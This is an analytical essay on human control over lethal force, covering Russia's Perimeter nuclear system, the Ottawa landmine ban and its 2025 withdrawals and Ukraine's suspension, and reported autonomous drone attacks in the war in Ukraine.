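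Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump in July 2025, and Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The once-secret system had become a public threat, but Medvedev's remark does not show how it works.

Changes in Russian nuclear doctrine may matter more. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Both would permit a launch before any explosion. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, and notes that the factors behind the Soviet preference for waiting have not changed. If Russia does now plan to launch on warning, Perimeter's crew could not prevent a launch based on a false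 alarm, because the leaders would already have given the order.

### The American and Chinese statement of 2024

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024, the US Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive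 human action.

The Lima statement is a single sentence, with no definitions or inspections, and Russia is not part of it. It also does not specify which human decision counts. The automatic system that Akhromeev reportedly rejected would still have required Soviet leaders to switch it on. A government could call that human control, although nobody would have decided to launch once the attack had begun. A stricter reading would require that a person make the final decision and be free to refuse, and it is not known whether Perimeter's crew is free to do so.

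## The landmine ban and the states that left it, 1997 to 2026

Armies had relied on anti-personnel landmines for decades when 122 governments agreed in 1997 to give them up. Their treaty, known as the Ottawa Convention or the Mine Ban Treaty, eventually included every member of the European Union. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, the threat from Russia led five countries on its border to give notice that they were leaving the treaty, and Ukraine to declare that it had suspended it.

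### What the Convention prohibits

*Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) defines anti-personnel mines as munitions designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Mines that only a vehicle can set off remain legal, as do charges that a soldier fires by command. The same device can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its trigger. A directional fragmentation mine, which sprays metal towards one side, is legal if a soldier watches the ground and fires it, but illegal with a tripwire, because the victim sets it off.

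Members of the Ottawa Convention agree "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, obtain, store or supply anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot attach reservations. Unlike the 1907 convention on naval mines, or the Geneva Protocol with its reservations, the Ottawa Convention binds a member even if its enemy never joined and is already laying anti-personnel mines.

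The treaty could be this strict because its supporters negotiated it outside the usual forum. Talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments have also discussed autonomous weapons, require every state to agree. In 1996 they produced only a protocol that limits how armies use mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. They did so in December 1997, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Proceeding without their agreement made a ban without exceptions possible, but it also meant that the treaty did not bind Russia, whose army its eastern European members feared most.

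The ban still had large results. Landmine Monitor 2026, the campaign's latest annual survey, counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives a newer count of at least 65, taken from Landmine Monitor 2026. That count includes territories that are not states and places where contamination is only suspected, so it does not show a sudden reversal.

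### How Article 20 works

Article 20 gives every member the right to withdraw. A departing state must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends.

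A state's withdrawal is delayed if it is at war on the day its six-month notice period expires. A government that gives notice on 1 March would normally be free of the ban on 1 September. But if an enemy invades on 1 August and is still fighting on 1 September, the ban binds the government until the war ends.

Article 20 keeps members from leaving when they are most tempted to, but it also gives them a reason to leave early. Suppose that a state loses *C* by withdrawing, in reputation and future harm to civilians, and that having mines would spare it a loss of *G* in a war that it expects with probability *p*. If it could withdraw after an attack, it could wait and lose *C* only if the war came. Under Article 20 it cannot wait, so it gains from withdrawing in peacetime whenever *pG* is greater than *C*, as it is when *G* is twenty times *C* and the chance of war is one in ten.

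Article 20 gives states one reason to withdraw before a war, and the years needed to replace destroyed mines give them another. Withdrawing in peacetime also has an advantage over deciding during a war, since parliaments can debate it and other governments have six months to object. But even if members cannot leave a ban during a war, its strength depends on their willingness to stay when they think a war is possible.

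### Five withdrawals

All five withdrawals followed this procedure, and none of the five states was at war when the six months ran out.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had recommended leaving the treaty in a joint statement in March 2025. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the alliance's eastern edge. Similarly, Finland decided to leave after assessing its defence needs "in the deteriorated security environment", according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*.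 Parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, called mines a defensive weapon well suited to Finnish terrain (Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*).

The Finnish ministry also said that Finland remained committed to the Convention's humanitarian objectives and would keep supporting mine clearance abroad. Finland clearly recognised the long-term danger, since it affirmed the ban's purpose in the same statement that announced its exit. The evidence of an acute threat is weaker. The government described a worse environment but did not predict an invasion within a few years, and all five states had NATO's promise of collective defence. Their position was closer to the moderate-threat case in the earlier calculation, with a rival that had already adopted the weapon. Russia had never accepted the ban and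 was using mines extensively in Ukraine, so the five states had little hope that it would return their restraint.

Finland stayed in the treaty for more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Norway, which also borders Russia, is still a member, so fear of Russia cannot by itself explain the timing of the withdrawals. Anna Savolainen studied Finland's withdrawal in a paper published on 3 November 2026 by FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Savolainen points to political shifts in the United States and Finland, Finland's demography and economy, and above all new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine.

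These causes probably reinforced one another. A country with fewer young people to conscript has more use for a cheap weapon that helps a small force hold ground, and doubts about American help make weapons under national control more valuable. The last factor concerns how Russia fights as well as whether it will attack, so Finnish planners could have come to value mines more even if their estimate of the probability of war had not changed.

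The withdrawals also affect countries that stayed. Sweden leads the NATO land force planned for Finland, but under its strict reading of the Convention, its troops cannot transport anti-personnel mines, help plan operations that involve them, or operate in sectors where Finns have laid them. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports Savolainen's warning that Swedish personnel could face criminal liability. Savolainen calls the change an unusual "bottom-up-induced strategic revision" for NATO, in which individual members moved first and the alliance now has to adapt. Sweden could loosen its reading of the treaty to make cooperation easier, and Finland's exit would then have weakened the ban in a country that remains a party to it.

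### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war, and under Article 20 a withdrawal would not have freed it from the ban until the fighting ended. In late June 2025 a member of parliament announced that President Volodymyr Zelensky had signed a decree to quit the treaty, as Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Moves to Exit Anti-Personnel Landmine Ban Treaty*. On 17 July Ukraine instead suspended the treaty's operation and notified the other members through the UN, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*.

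Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised the government for introducing, adopting and signing the suspension law within days and without public consultation. The law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. To invoke it, a state must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

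Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues that the claim fails on the first condition. The negotiators foresaw war, because Article 20 covers what happens when a member at war tries to leave, and the promise in Article 1 applies in all circumstances. Ukraine could correctly answer that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale by a neighbour that had promised to respect its borders, but the Convention does not distinguish between small wars and large ones. It also has no clause that permits suspension.

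Other members agreed with the critics. Meeting in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine, they declared in their final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Arms Control Today, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Global Rift attributes the same view to the UN and Canada, and Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful but the five withdrawals legal. The legal case against Ukraine is convincing, because if war were enough to suspend the Convention, the Convention would restrain its members only in peacetime, when they have little reason to lay mines.

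Whether Ukraine was morally wrong to suspend the treaty remains open. Human Rights Watch (2025) accepts that Russia poses an existential threat to Ukraine but warns that the suspension makes further civilian casualties more likely. Under Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency, a government facing such a threat may break a rule but must admit that it is doing so. Ukraine instead claimed that the rule no longer applied. Openly breaking the treaty would have damaged it less but exposed Ukraine to more criticism from governments whose help it needed.

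Ukraine meets all three conditions for an override more clearly than the five states that withdrew. It had accepted the humanitarian case for the ban by joining, it faced an enemy occupying its territory, and it suspended the ban. It also presented the suspension as temporary. A draft law of July 2025 would end the suspension when the war with Russia ends, but contains a long list of criteria for deciding when that has happened, according to a legal analysis by Human Rights Watch (2025). Ukraine could therefore resume compliance on its own terms, unless the war ends in a ceasefire with both armies still in place and expecting another attack.

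### The return of production

Finland finished destroying its old stockpile of about a million mines in 2015. It kept some for training in detection and clearance, and reported having 15,851 of these in 2021, according to *Finland*, a page by the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. It now plans to make a million new mines at home, as Newdick reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026).

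Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, puts the cost of Finland's planned mines at about €100 million and the start of production in 2028. That would be about €100 per mine, but the figures call for caution given their source. *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (Euromaidan Press, January 2026) reported that Finland expected the first models in 2027, which could refer to an earlier stage than full production.

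In February 2026, less than a month after the withdrawal took effect, the army was training conscripts at Kajaani without waiting for new mines. Rabechault's *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (2026) describes them stretching tripwires between pine trees. Savolainen expects the forces to begin by fitting tripwires to the directional mines they already have, and to reach full capability by the end of 2027. This conversion reverses the legal distinction that Finland accepted when it joined the treaty in 2012, because a tripwire would set off the mine without a soldier deciding to fire.

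Poland has similar plans. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries intend to produce millions of anti-personnel mines between them. The United States has also loosened its rules. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to its policy, although Ukraine had joined a treaty that forbade it to acquire them. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive 2022 policy.

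Some safeguards remain. American officials said that the mines sent to Ukraine run on batteries and become inert within two weeks at most, much as Britain had wanted naval mines to become safe after a time. The five former members are still bound by the UN forum's 1996 protocol, which requires armies to record where they lay mines, and either to fence, mark and guard the area or to use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. These rules are weaker than a ban and depend on how carefully soldiers follow them under fire. Russia is a party to the same protocol, and its conduct in Ukraine gives little reason to expect the protocol to achieve much.

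### Whether the mines are worth the harm

A minefield slows attackers, pushes them towards ground where defenders can shoot at them and lets a small force cover a longer front, though it rarely stops an attack by itself. This is attractive to Finland, whose border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Anti-personnel mines also protect anti-vehicle mines, which the ban does not cover, from engineers who could otherwise clear a path for tanks on foot. Anti-vehicle mines alone do not stop soldiers on foot, and Russian infantry in Ukraine often advances that way in small groups.

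In Officerstidningen's *Slutreplik* (2026), a reply to the head of the Swedish Red Cross, Swedish supporters of anti-personnel mines called them a "necessary evil" that would protect the population and reduce their own army's losses. This moral argument is stronger than denying the harm, but it depends on the mines saving more lives than they take.

The best recent evidence for the military value of anti-personnel mines comes from Russia's use of them. Deep Russian minefields did much to halt Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that mass use of anti-personnel mines has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage", though it was defending Ukraine's own suspension of the ban. The 2023 minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the Convention allows, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones covered the fields. The campaign shows that defended minefields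 work, but not how much weaker they would have been without the prohibited mines. Finland needed to make that comparison, because it could have kept anti-vehicle mines and charges that soldiers fire by command without leaving the treaty.

Older evidence is less favourable. A study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1996 reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that anti-personnel mines had made little difference to how they ended. The Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, however, and the study predates cheap drones. Drones could make mines more useful, because they can kill soldiers whom a minefield has slowed down, or less useful, because they can do much of what armies once needed mines for.

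Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians, and half of those civilians were children, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891 casualties.

Syria had 1,602 casualties, an increase of more than half. The fall of the Assad government at the end of 2024 allowed large numbers of people to return home, many to land that still contained mines and unexploded shells. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the Monitor's editors, called it "a post-war crisis". The Syrian figures are the clearest recent example of the long-term danger that the Convention's founders had in mind, because the victims were hurt after the fighting had largely ended.

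The total shows the harm mines do where armies lay them carelessly or in large numbers. It does not measure the effect of the withdrawals, because it includes vehicle mines, improvised mines and other unexploded munitions, and neither Myanmar nor Syria belongs to the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) states that new use, production and acquisition contributed to the toll, but Finland's and Poland's plans cannot have contributed, because the ban still bound both countries throughout 2025.

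Supporters can reply that Finland would lay its mines on its own soil, keep maps and clear them afterwards. If the mines deter an attack, they might never leave their depots. This makes the risk to Finnish civilians much smaller than the global totals suggest. That promise would be harder to keep in a long war, when the front moves and units lose officers and records. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) adds that armed drones now deliver anti-personnel mines and can scatter them well away from any fenced field.

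Clearing mines is also far slower than laying them. In 2025, deminers worldwide cleared about 163 square kilometres of mined land and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. Finland's planned order alone is nearly nine times that number. In February 2026, Ukraine's national mine action platform listed about 132,000 square kilometres as possibly contaminated, which would take about 800 years to clear at the 2025 worldwide pace. The actual time will be much shorter, because surveys usually show that most suspected land is safe, but farmers cannot use the land with confidence until someone has checked it.

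Campaigners fear the precedent as much as the mines themselves. Human Rights Watch calls the withdrawals "harmful, albeit lawful", because other governments may conclude that the ban is only for countries without dangerous neighbours. So far only five members have left, all of them bordering Russia, and the treaty still has 162 members after Lebanon's recent accession.

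## Autonomous drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and small drones have become its main weapon. Both armies use terminal guidance, which steers a drone during its final approach to a target, and both have reportedly tested drones that choose their own targets. Some of the Ukrainians responsible for these drones have publicly warned about the long-term consequences. Unlike the Chicago scientists of 1945, they are doing so while the enemy they fear is still attacking.

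### Why the war favours autonomy

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who sold cameras to pet owners before the invasion and then founded the drone-software company The Fourth Law, says they cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties at the front. In Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*, a podcast interview recorded in April 2026, he said one costs about $400, a tenth as much as an artillery shell. He estimated that Ukraine produced about 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia perhaps a fifth fewer. Ukraine's public target for 2026 was 7 million. These figures cover every kind of FPV drone, and Azhnyuk would not disclose what share of the damage came from autonomous ones.

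A pilot depends on one radio link for commands and another for video, and the enemy can jam either. The ground can also block the signal. Over flat terrain, a station at ground level can reach a drone flying *h* metres up to a distance of roughly 4.1√*h* kilometres, which is 41 kilometres at a height of 100 metres but only 18 at 20 metres. Many Ukrainian strikes take place 30 to 40 kilometres away, so a drone that had a good signal while cruising loses it as it dives towards a vehicle. Azhnyuk says the pilot may see nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres, and a hill or a wood makes this worse.

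A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone solves both problems, but it is heavy. Twenty kilometres of cable adds about three kilograms, so the drone must be larger and can still carry only one or two kilograms of explosive. Thirty kilometres is close to the practical limit. In early 2026 the price also rose from about $4 to $32 per kilometre, because AI data centre builders were buying the same fibre. At that price, 20 kilometres of cable cost $640, more than an ordinary FPV drone.

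Ukraine is short of soldiers. Training a pilot takes a couple of months, and pilots have become prime targets. Euromaidan Press reported that a person struggles to fly more than five drones at once, while software might control hundreds. The same article describes a fear of falling behind. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, warned that the first side to achieve a breakthrough in military AI might gain a lead the other could never close.

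### Azhnyuk's five levels

Azhnyuk based his scale of drone autonomy on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Each level adds a function to those below it.

| Level | What the software takes over | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal guidance: steering the last 500 metres or so, after the pilot has locked on | A person |
| 2 | Bombing | A person |
| 3 | Detecting targets and deciding to attack | Software |
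| 4 | Navigating to the area | Software |
| 5 | Taking off and landing | Software |

A drone becomes an autonomous weapon at level three. Levels four and five save labour and make jamming less effective, but they don't give the software any further decisions about whom to kill. Engineers could build a drone that navigates by itself but waits for a person to approve the target. The scale therefore measures how much work the software does rather than how much control people give up.

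With all five levels in place, a soldier would mark the enemy's position on a smartphone, and the drone would fly there, find a target, bomb it and return with video of the result. Azhnyuk says a human still makes the initial decision, as a gunner does when firing a shell. The comparison is only partly right, because a gunner chooses the point of impact, within the gun's margin of error, while the soldier chooses an area and software finds the targets in it.

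The best evidence of a military gain concerns level one. Azhnyuk reports that terminal guidance raised one Ukrainian commander's mission success rate from 20 to 71 per cent, so a successful strike took an average of 1.4 drones instead of five. The zone in which the unit was almost certain to destroy an enemy grew from three kilometres to ten. These figures come from the seller and describe a single user, but a large improvement is plausible because pilots had been losing their signal just before impact.

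His estimate for full autonomy is much less credible. He expects it to make an FPV drone 10,000 times as capable. He gets this figure by multiplying a hundredfold increase in the number of people who could use one by tenfold increases in both success rate and use per drone. But a success rate that starts at 20 per cent can rise at most fivefold.

Drones have become autonomous more slowly than promoters expected. In 2024 the drone commander Robert Brovdi predicted fully autonomous flight within as little as six months, according to The Decoder's *Ukrainian drones could fly autonomously within six months, says drone unit commander*. In October 2025 the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that such a system did not yet exist, although Ukraine had partly implemented it in some devices. CSIS similarly found in *Ukraine's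 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI had improved single functions, such as recognising or tracking targets, but that systems did not typically find, select and attack a target by themselves.

In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said they were using the Bumblebee, a drone made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, its software picks out a particular target from a stored set, locks on and attacks, with or without a pilot. In late July, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, told Kramer that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*,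 2026). Ukraine had not yet put it into mass production.

### What the adopters say about the danger

Zelensky gave the most prominent warning in his address to the United Nations on 24 September 2025 (President of Ukraine, *Speech by the President During the General Debate*, 2025). He said that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because this one included AI, and that drones would soon attack people and infrastructure with no human involved except the few who controlled the AI systems. He called for immediate global rules on AI in weapons, which he considered as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

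In the same speech he defended Ukraine's long-range drones, some of which could fly 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres. "We had no choice but to build them", he said. He described the simpler drones that had stopped movement along the front line as "without AI – yet", which was incomplete, since Ukrainian troops were already using terminal guidance. He did not say that Ukraine was building the weapons he wanted to regulate, so the case that the war overrode his caution rests on what his government did afterwards. Less than a year after he had publicly warned of the danger, it tested self-targeting drones in Crimea.

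Zelensky could reply that a state may want a rule for everyone and still arm itself until the rule exists. He proposed stopping Russia first, arguing that only then would the world have a real chance of keeping the arms race from ending in catastrophe. He also announced that Ukraine would open its weapons exports. Exports would help pay for the war and arm Ukraine's friends, but they would also spread the technology before any rules existed.

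Azhnyuk defends the same order of priorities with an analogy. Someone who meets a wolf in the forest deals first with "the wolf that wants to eat you" and consults Greenpeace afterwards. He argues that only a world with a single government could safely work out every consequence before building anything. Later in the interview he discusses an AI that would command whole armies. Thinking about the safety of such systems is very important, he says, but "that thinking should not slow you down in developing them", because an enemy that deployed them first might act a thousand times faster.

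If Ukraine faces conquest, a delay that loses the war would be a poor way to reduce a later risk. But unlike the wolf in Azhnyuk's analogy, Russia and other states can learn from each Ukrainian advance, as the Allies learned from Germany's use of chlorine, so part of the later danger comes from how Ukraine deals with the present one. Azhnyuk's rule also goes further than his analogy requires. Some safety measures take little time, and a country could adopt those while rejecting any that would delay a weapon it needed. Asked what the danger was, he mentioned only "wrong decisions", including decisions about the army's own soldiers, which is a narrower concern than the arms race that worried Zelensky.

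As defence minister, Fedorov told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* that "the risks are not as high as you think". His aides added that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry was offering companies from allied countries more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos for training AI. Some of the videos show how people run or hide as a drone closes in, and developers could use that footage to build software for hunting people.

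Fedorov also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" because countries that had them would be protected. Zelensky had used the same comparison to argue for limits. Fedorov wants robots to do the fighting so that Ukrainian soldiers survive, and he expects that there will be no people left at the front. He faced the same enemy as Zelensky and did more than almost anyone to promote autonomous weapons, but he did not believe in the long-term danger, so his support for them was not a case of a wartime threat overriding caution.

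Brovdi now commands Ukraine's drone forces, and Russia has put a $20 million bounty on him, according to Amir (2026), in *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. Yet in September 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of AI in war and called autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium", as the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported. Earlier, while still commanding a regiment, he said in an interview for Ukrinform's *Drones to independently identify targets due to AI* that drones would become more threatening once AI could identify targets on a mass scale, and that prototypes had already seen combat.

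Brovdi kept working on autonomous drones. When he made his forecast in 2024, he described tests of hundreds of AI systems meant to let drones decide where to fly and how to strike. He thus comes closer than Azhnyuk or Fedorov to the pattern of the atomic scientists, who helped build a weapon whose consequences they feared. But there is no public evidence that he has ordered an attack by fully autonomous drones.

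### The reported killings near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to *New Scientist* a test that he said took place two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Their operators had programmed them before launch and had no link to them once they switched to a "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Operators then flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

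If this is accurate, these may have been the first people killed in combat by fully autonomous drones, although the dispute over Turkish drones in Libya makes that uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. His account of the damage depends on his own side's inspection, and there is no published video of the attack.

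The lack of a recording is partly due to how such drones operate. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator's log or video feed, so investigators cannot easily tell whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. This also makes it hard to prove that such an attack happened at all. Later writers have nevertheless repeated the claim as fact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) states in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drones killed at least two combatants.

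The reported result also gives little support to claims that autonomy brings a great military advantage. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones hit about three targets, while ten ordinary drones would have hit about two at the 20 per cent success rate that Azhnyuk quotes for pilots without terminal guidance. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Kokhanovskyy had since moved on to a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step.

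### A rule without a policy

UNITED24 Media reports that the current rules of Ukraine's defence ministry forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. It reports in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Ukraine therefore seems to have rules for operators but no broader policy that, like the American directive, defines autonomy, names the people who can approve exceptions and requires testing and review.

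Accounts of the rule differ. Mako describes it as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception, while in UNITED24 Media's version, software can steer the drone after a person has verified the target. UNITED24 Media's version makes more sense. Mako's cannot be literally true, because Ukrainian troops openly use terminal guidance, which is AI in that final stage.

The Crimean tests are harder to reconcile with the rule. Nobody can verify the final target of a drone that has no radio link, and Fedorov had led the ministry whose rules require such verification. Most likely, the rule covers weapons in regular service but exempts experiments, or someone can waive it. Either would also explain the Bakhmut test, if the rule already existed in 2024. An exemption for experiments would be a large one in wartime, because testing a weapon on enemy soldiers means attacking them.

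Some safeguards come from the people who make and use the weapons. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically but cannot fire by themselves. Its representative told the BBC that the gun might shoot Ukrainian soldiers because the two sides may wear the same uniform. The company could enable automatic fire but is waiting for more experience at the front. Myronenko also wanted to leave the final decision to a person where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be present.

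Fear of hitting one's own troops is a dependable reason for restraint because it does not require goodwill towards the enemy. But it weakens as recognition software improves, and it does not apply deep inside enemy-held territory such as Crimea, where a drone will meet no Ukrainian soldiers. Mako also warns that software updates could change front-line practice faster than the rules change. He was writing about American forces, but Ukraine is under much greater pressure.

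### Russian drones and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

By October 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, had examined a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets without sending or receiving any signal. He says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russian forces used AI-guided V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Beskrestnov, who now advises Zelensky, expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to soon identify targets the same way.

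The first civilian deaths that investigators have attributed to an autonomous drone occurred in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer reconstructs the attack from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Russian operators had programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. There, its software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from images. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

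Several pieces of evidence support the claim that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Each drone contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed its types of target.

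Reporters could check only part of this. They saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The report did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the analysis of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. The existence of these drones is well established, but the evidence for their role in this attack comes largely from one party to the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Nvidia does not sell the product in Russia, but it is available on resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

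The victims died because the drone failed to clear a wall on its way to a civilian petrol station. A person had chosen that target, and the software did not mistake the victims for soldiers. A Russian pilot could have attacked the same place. Autonomy adds the ability to send such drones in waves, immune to radio jamming, with no pilot who could see people running and turn away.

Russia's tests do not look like a case of acute threat overriding caution. Russia began the war and does not face conquest by Ukraine, and its choice of petrol stations as targets gives no sign of caution. Its conduct still strengthens the argument of Ukrainians who favour autonomous drones, because it suggests that Russia would not reciprocate if Ukraine held back. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia, called the drones "a risk for the whole world".

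### Whether human approval is a formality

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to a system that works faster and carries more authority than they do. He argued that an operator who is right once when the machine is wrong does not change how the system works. Yet he does not expect Ukraine to hold back, because a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

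Azhnyuk gives an example that supports Hoskins. He imagined an AI system that proposes 1,027 targets for an officer to approve by pressing "okay", which is how he understood American targeting in the recent war in Iran. Spending one minute on each target would take the officer about 17 hours. In practice the officer would approve most of them on trust, but the procedure would still count as having a human in the loop.

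The criticism is weaker for terminal guidance, because an FPV pilot who locks on to a truck has already found it on live video, sometimes with a second drone watching, and makes one decision at a time. A person's approval is a real check when they have independent information, enough time and the freedom to refuse. The same conditions determine whether approval by the officers in the Perimeter bunker is a real check.

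Jamming removes the check altogether. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone flies without a link, human control is "reduced to an illusion", because nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. International criminal law requires a person who intended a particular attack, but the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case had selected "a target category, not a victim". Others reply that the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible for it. That principle is sound, but a court would struggle to apply it if the only record of the attack was destroyed with the drone.

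Supporters of autonomy answer that the alternatives are worse. Azhnyuk says a mortar round may land half a kilometre from its target, and he predicts that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons *without* AI. Unlike a shell, a drone with a camera can react to what it sees before it strikes. Guided drones probably spare some bystanders where they replace unguided shells.

But the relevant comparison is often with a piloted drone, which is already precise. Terminal guidance makes that drone more likely to hit the target its pilot chose. A level-three drone also has to choose the target correctly, and accuracy does not help if it chooses an ambulance, for example. When an interviewer asked Azhnyuk what would happen if fog rolled in and the software attacked the wrong thing, he answered with the mortar comparison. He later conceded that more complex behaviour creates more unusual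 situations in which software can fail. He also noted that very few civilians remain near the Ukrainian front, which makes such errors less deadly there than they would be in a city.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Those incentives are strongest where pilots cannot guide a drone to its target by radio or cable, and requiring human approval would mean giving up the attack. Judging by its rule and its tests, Ukraine may still give up such attacks in some places and allow them without human approval in others.

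### Prospects for restraint after the war

A ceasefire would remove some of the pressure, because armies would have less jamming to overcome and fewer pilots to replace, but the software, training data and companies would remain. Fedorov says that the shift to robotic warfare has gone too far to reverse, and The Fourth Law's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave an interview in October 2026 under the headline that stopping development was already impossible, though both men have an interest in that being true.

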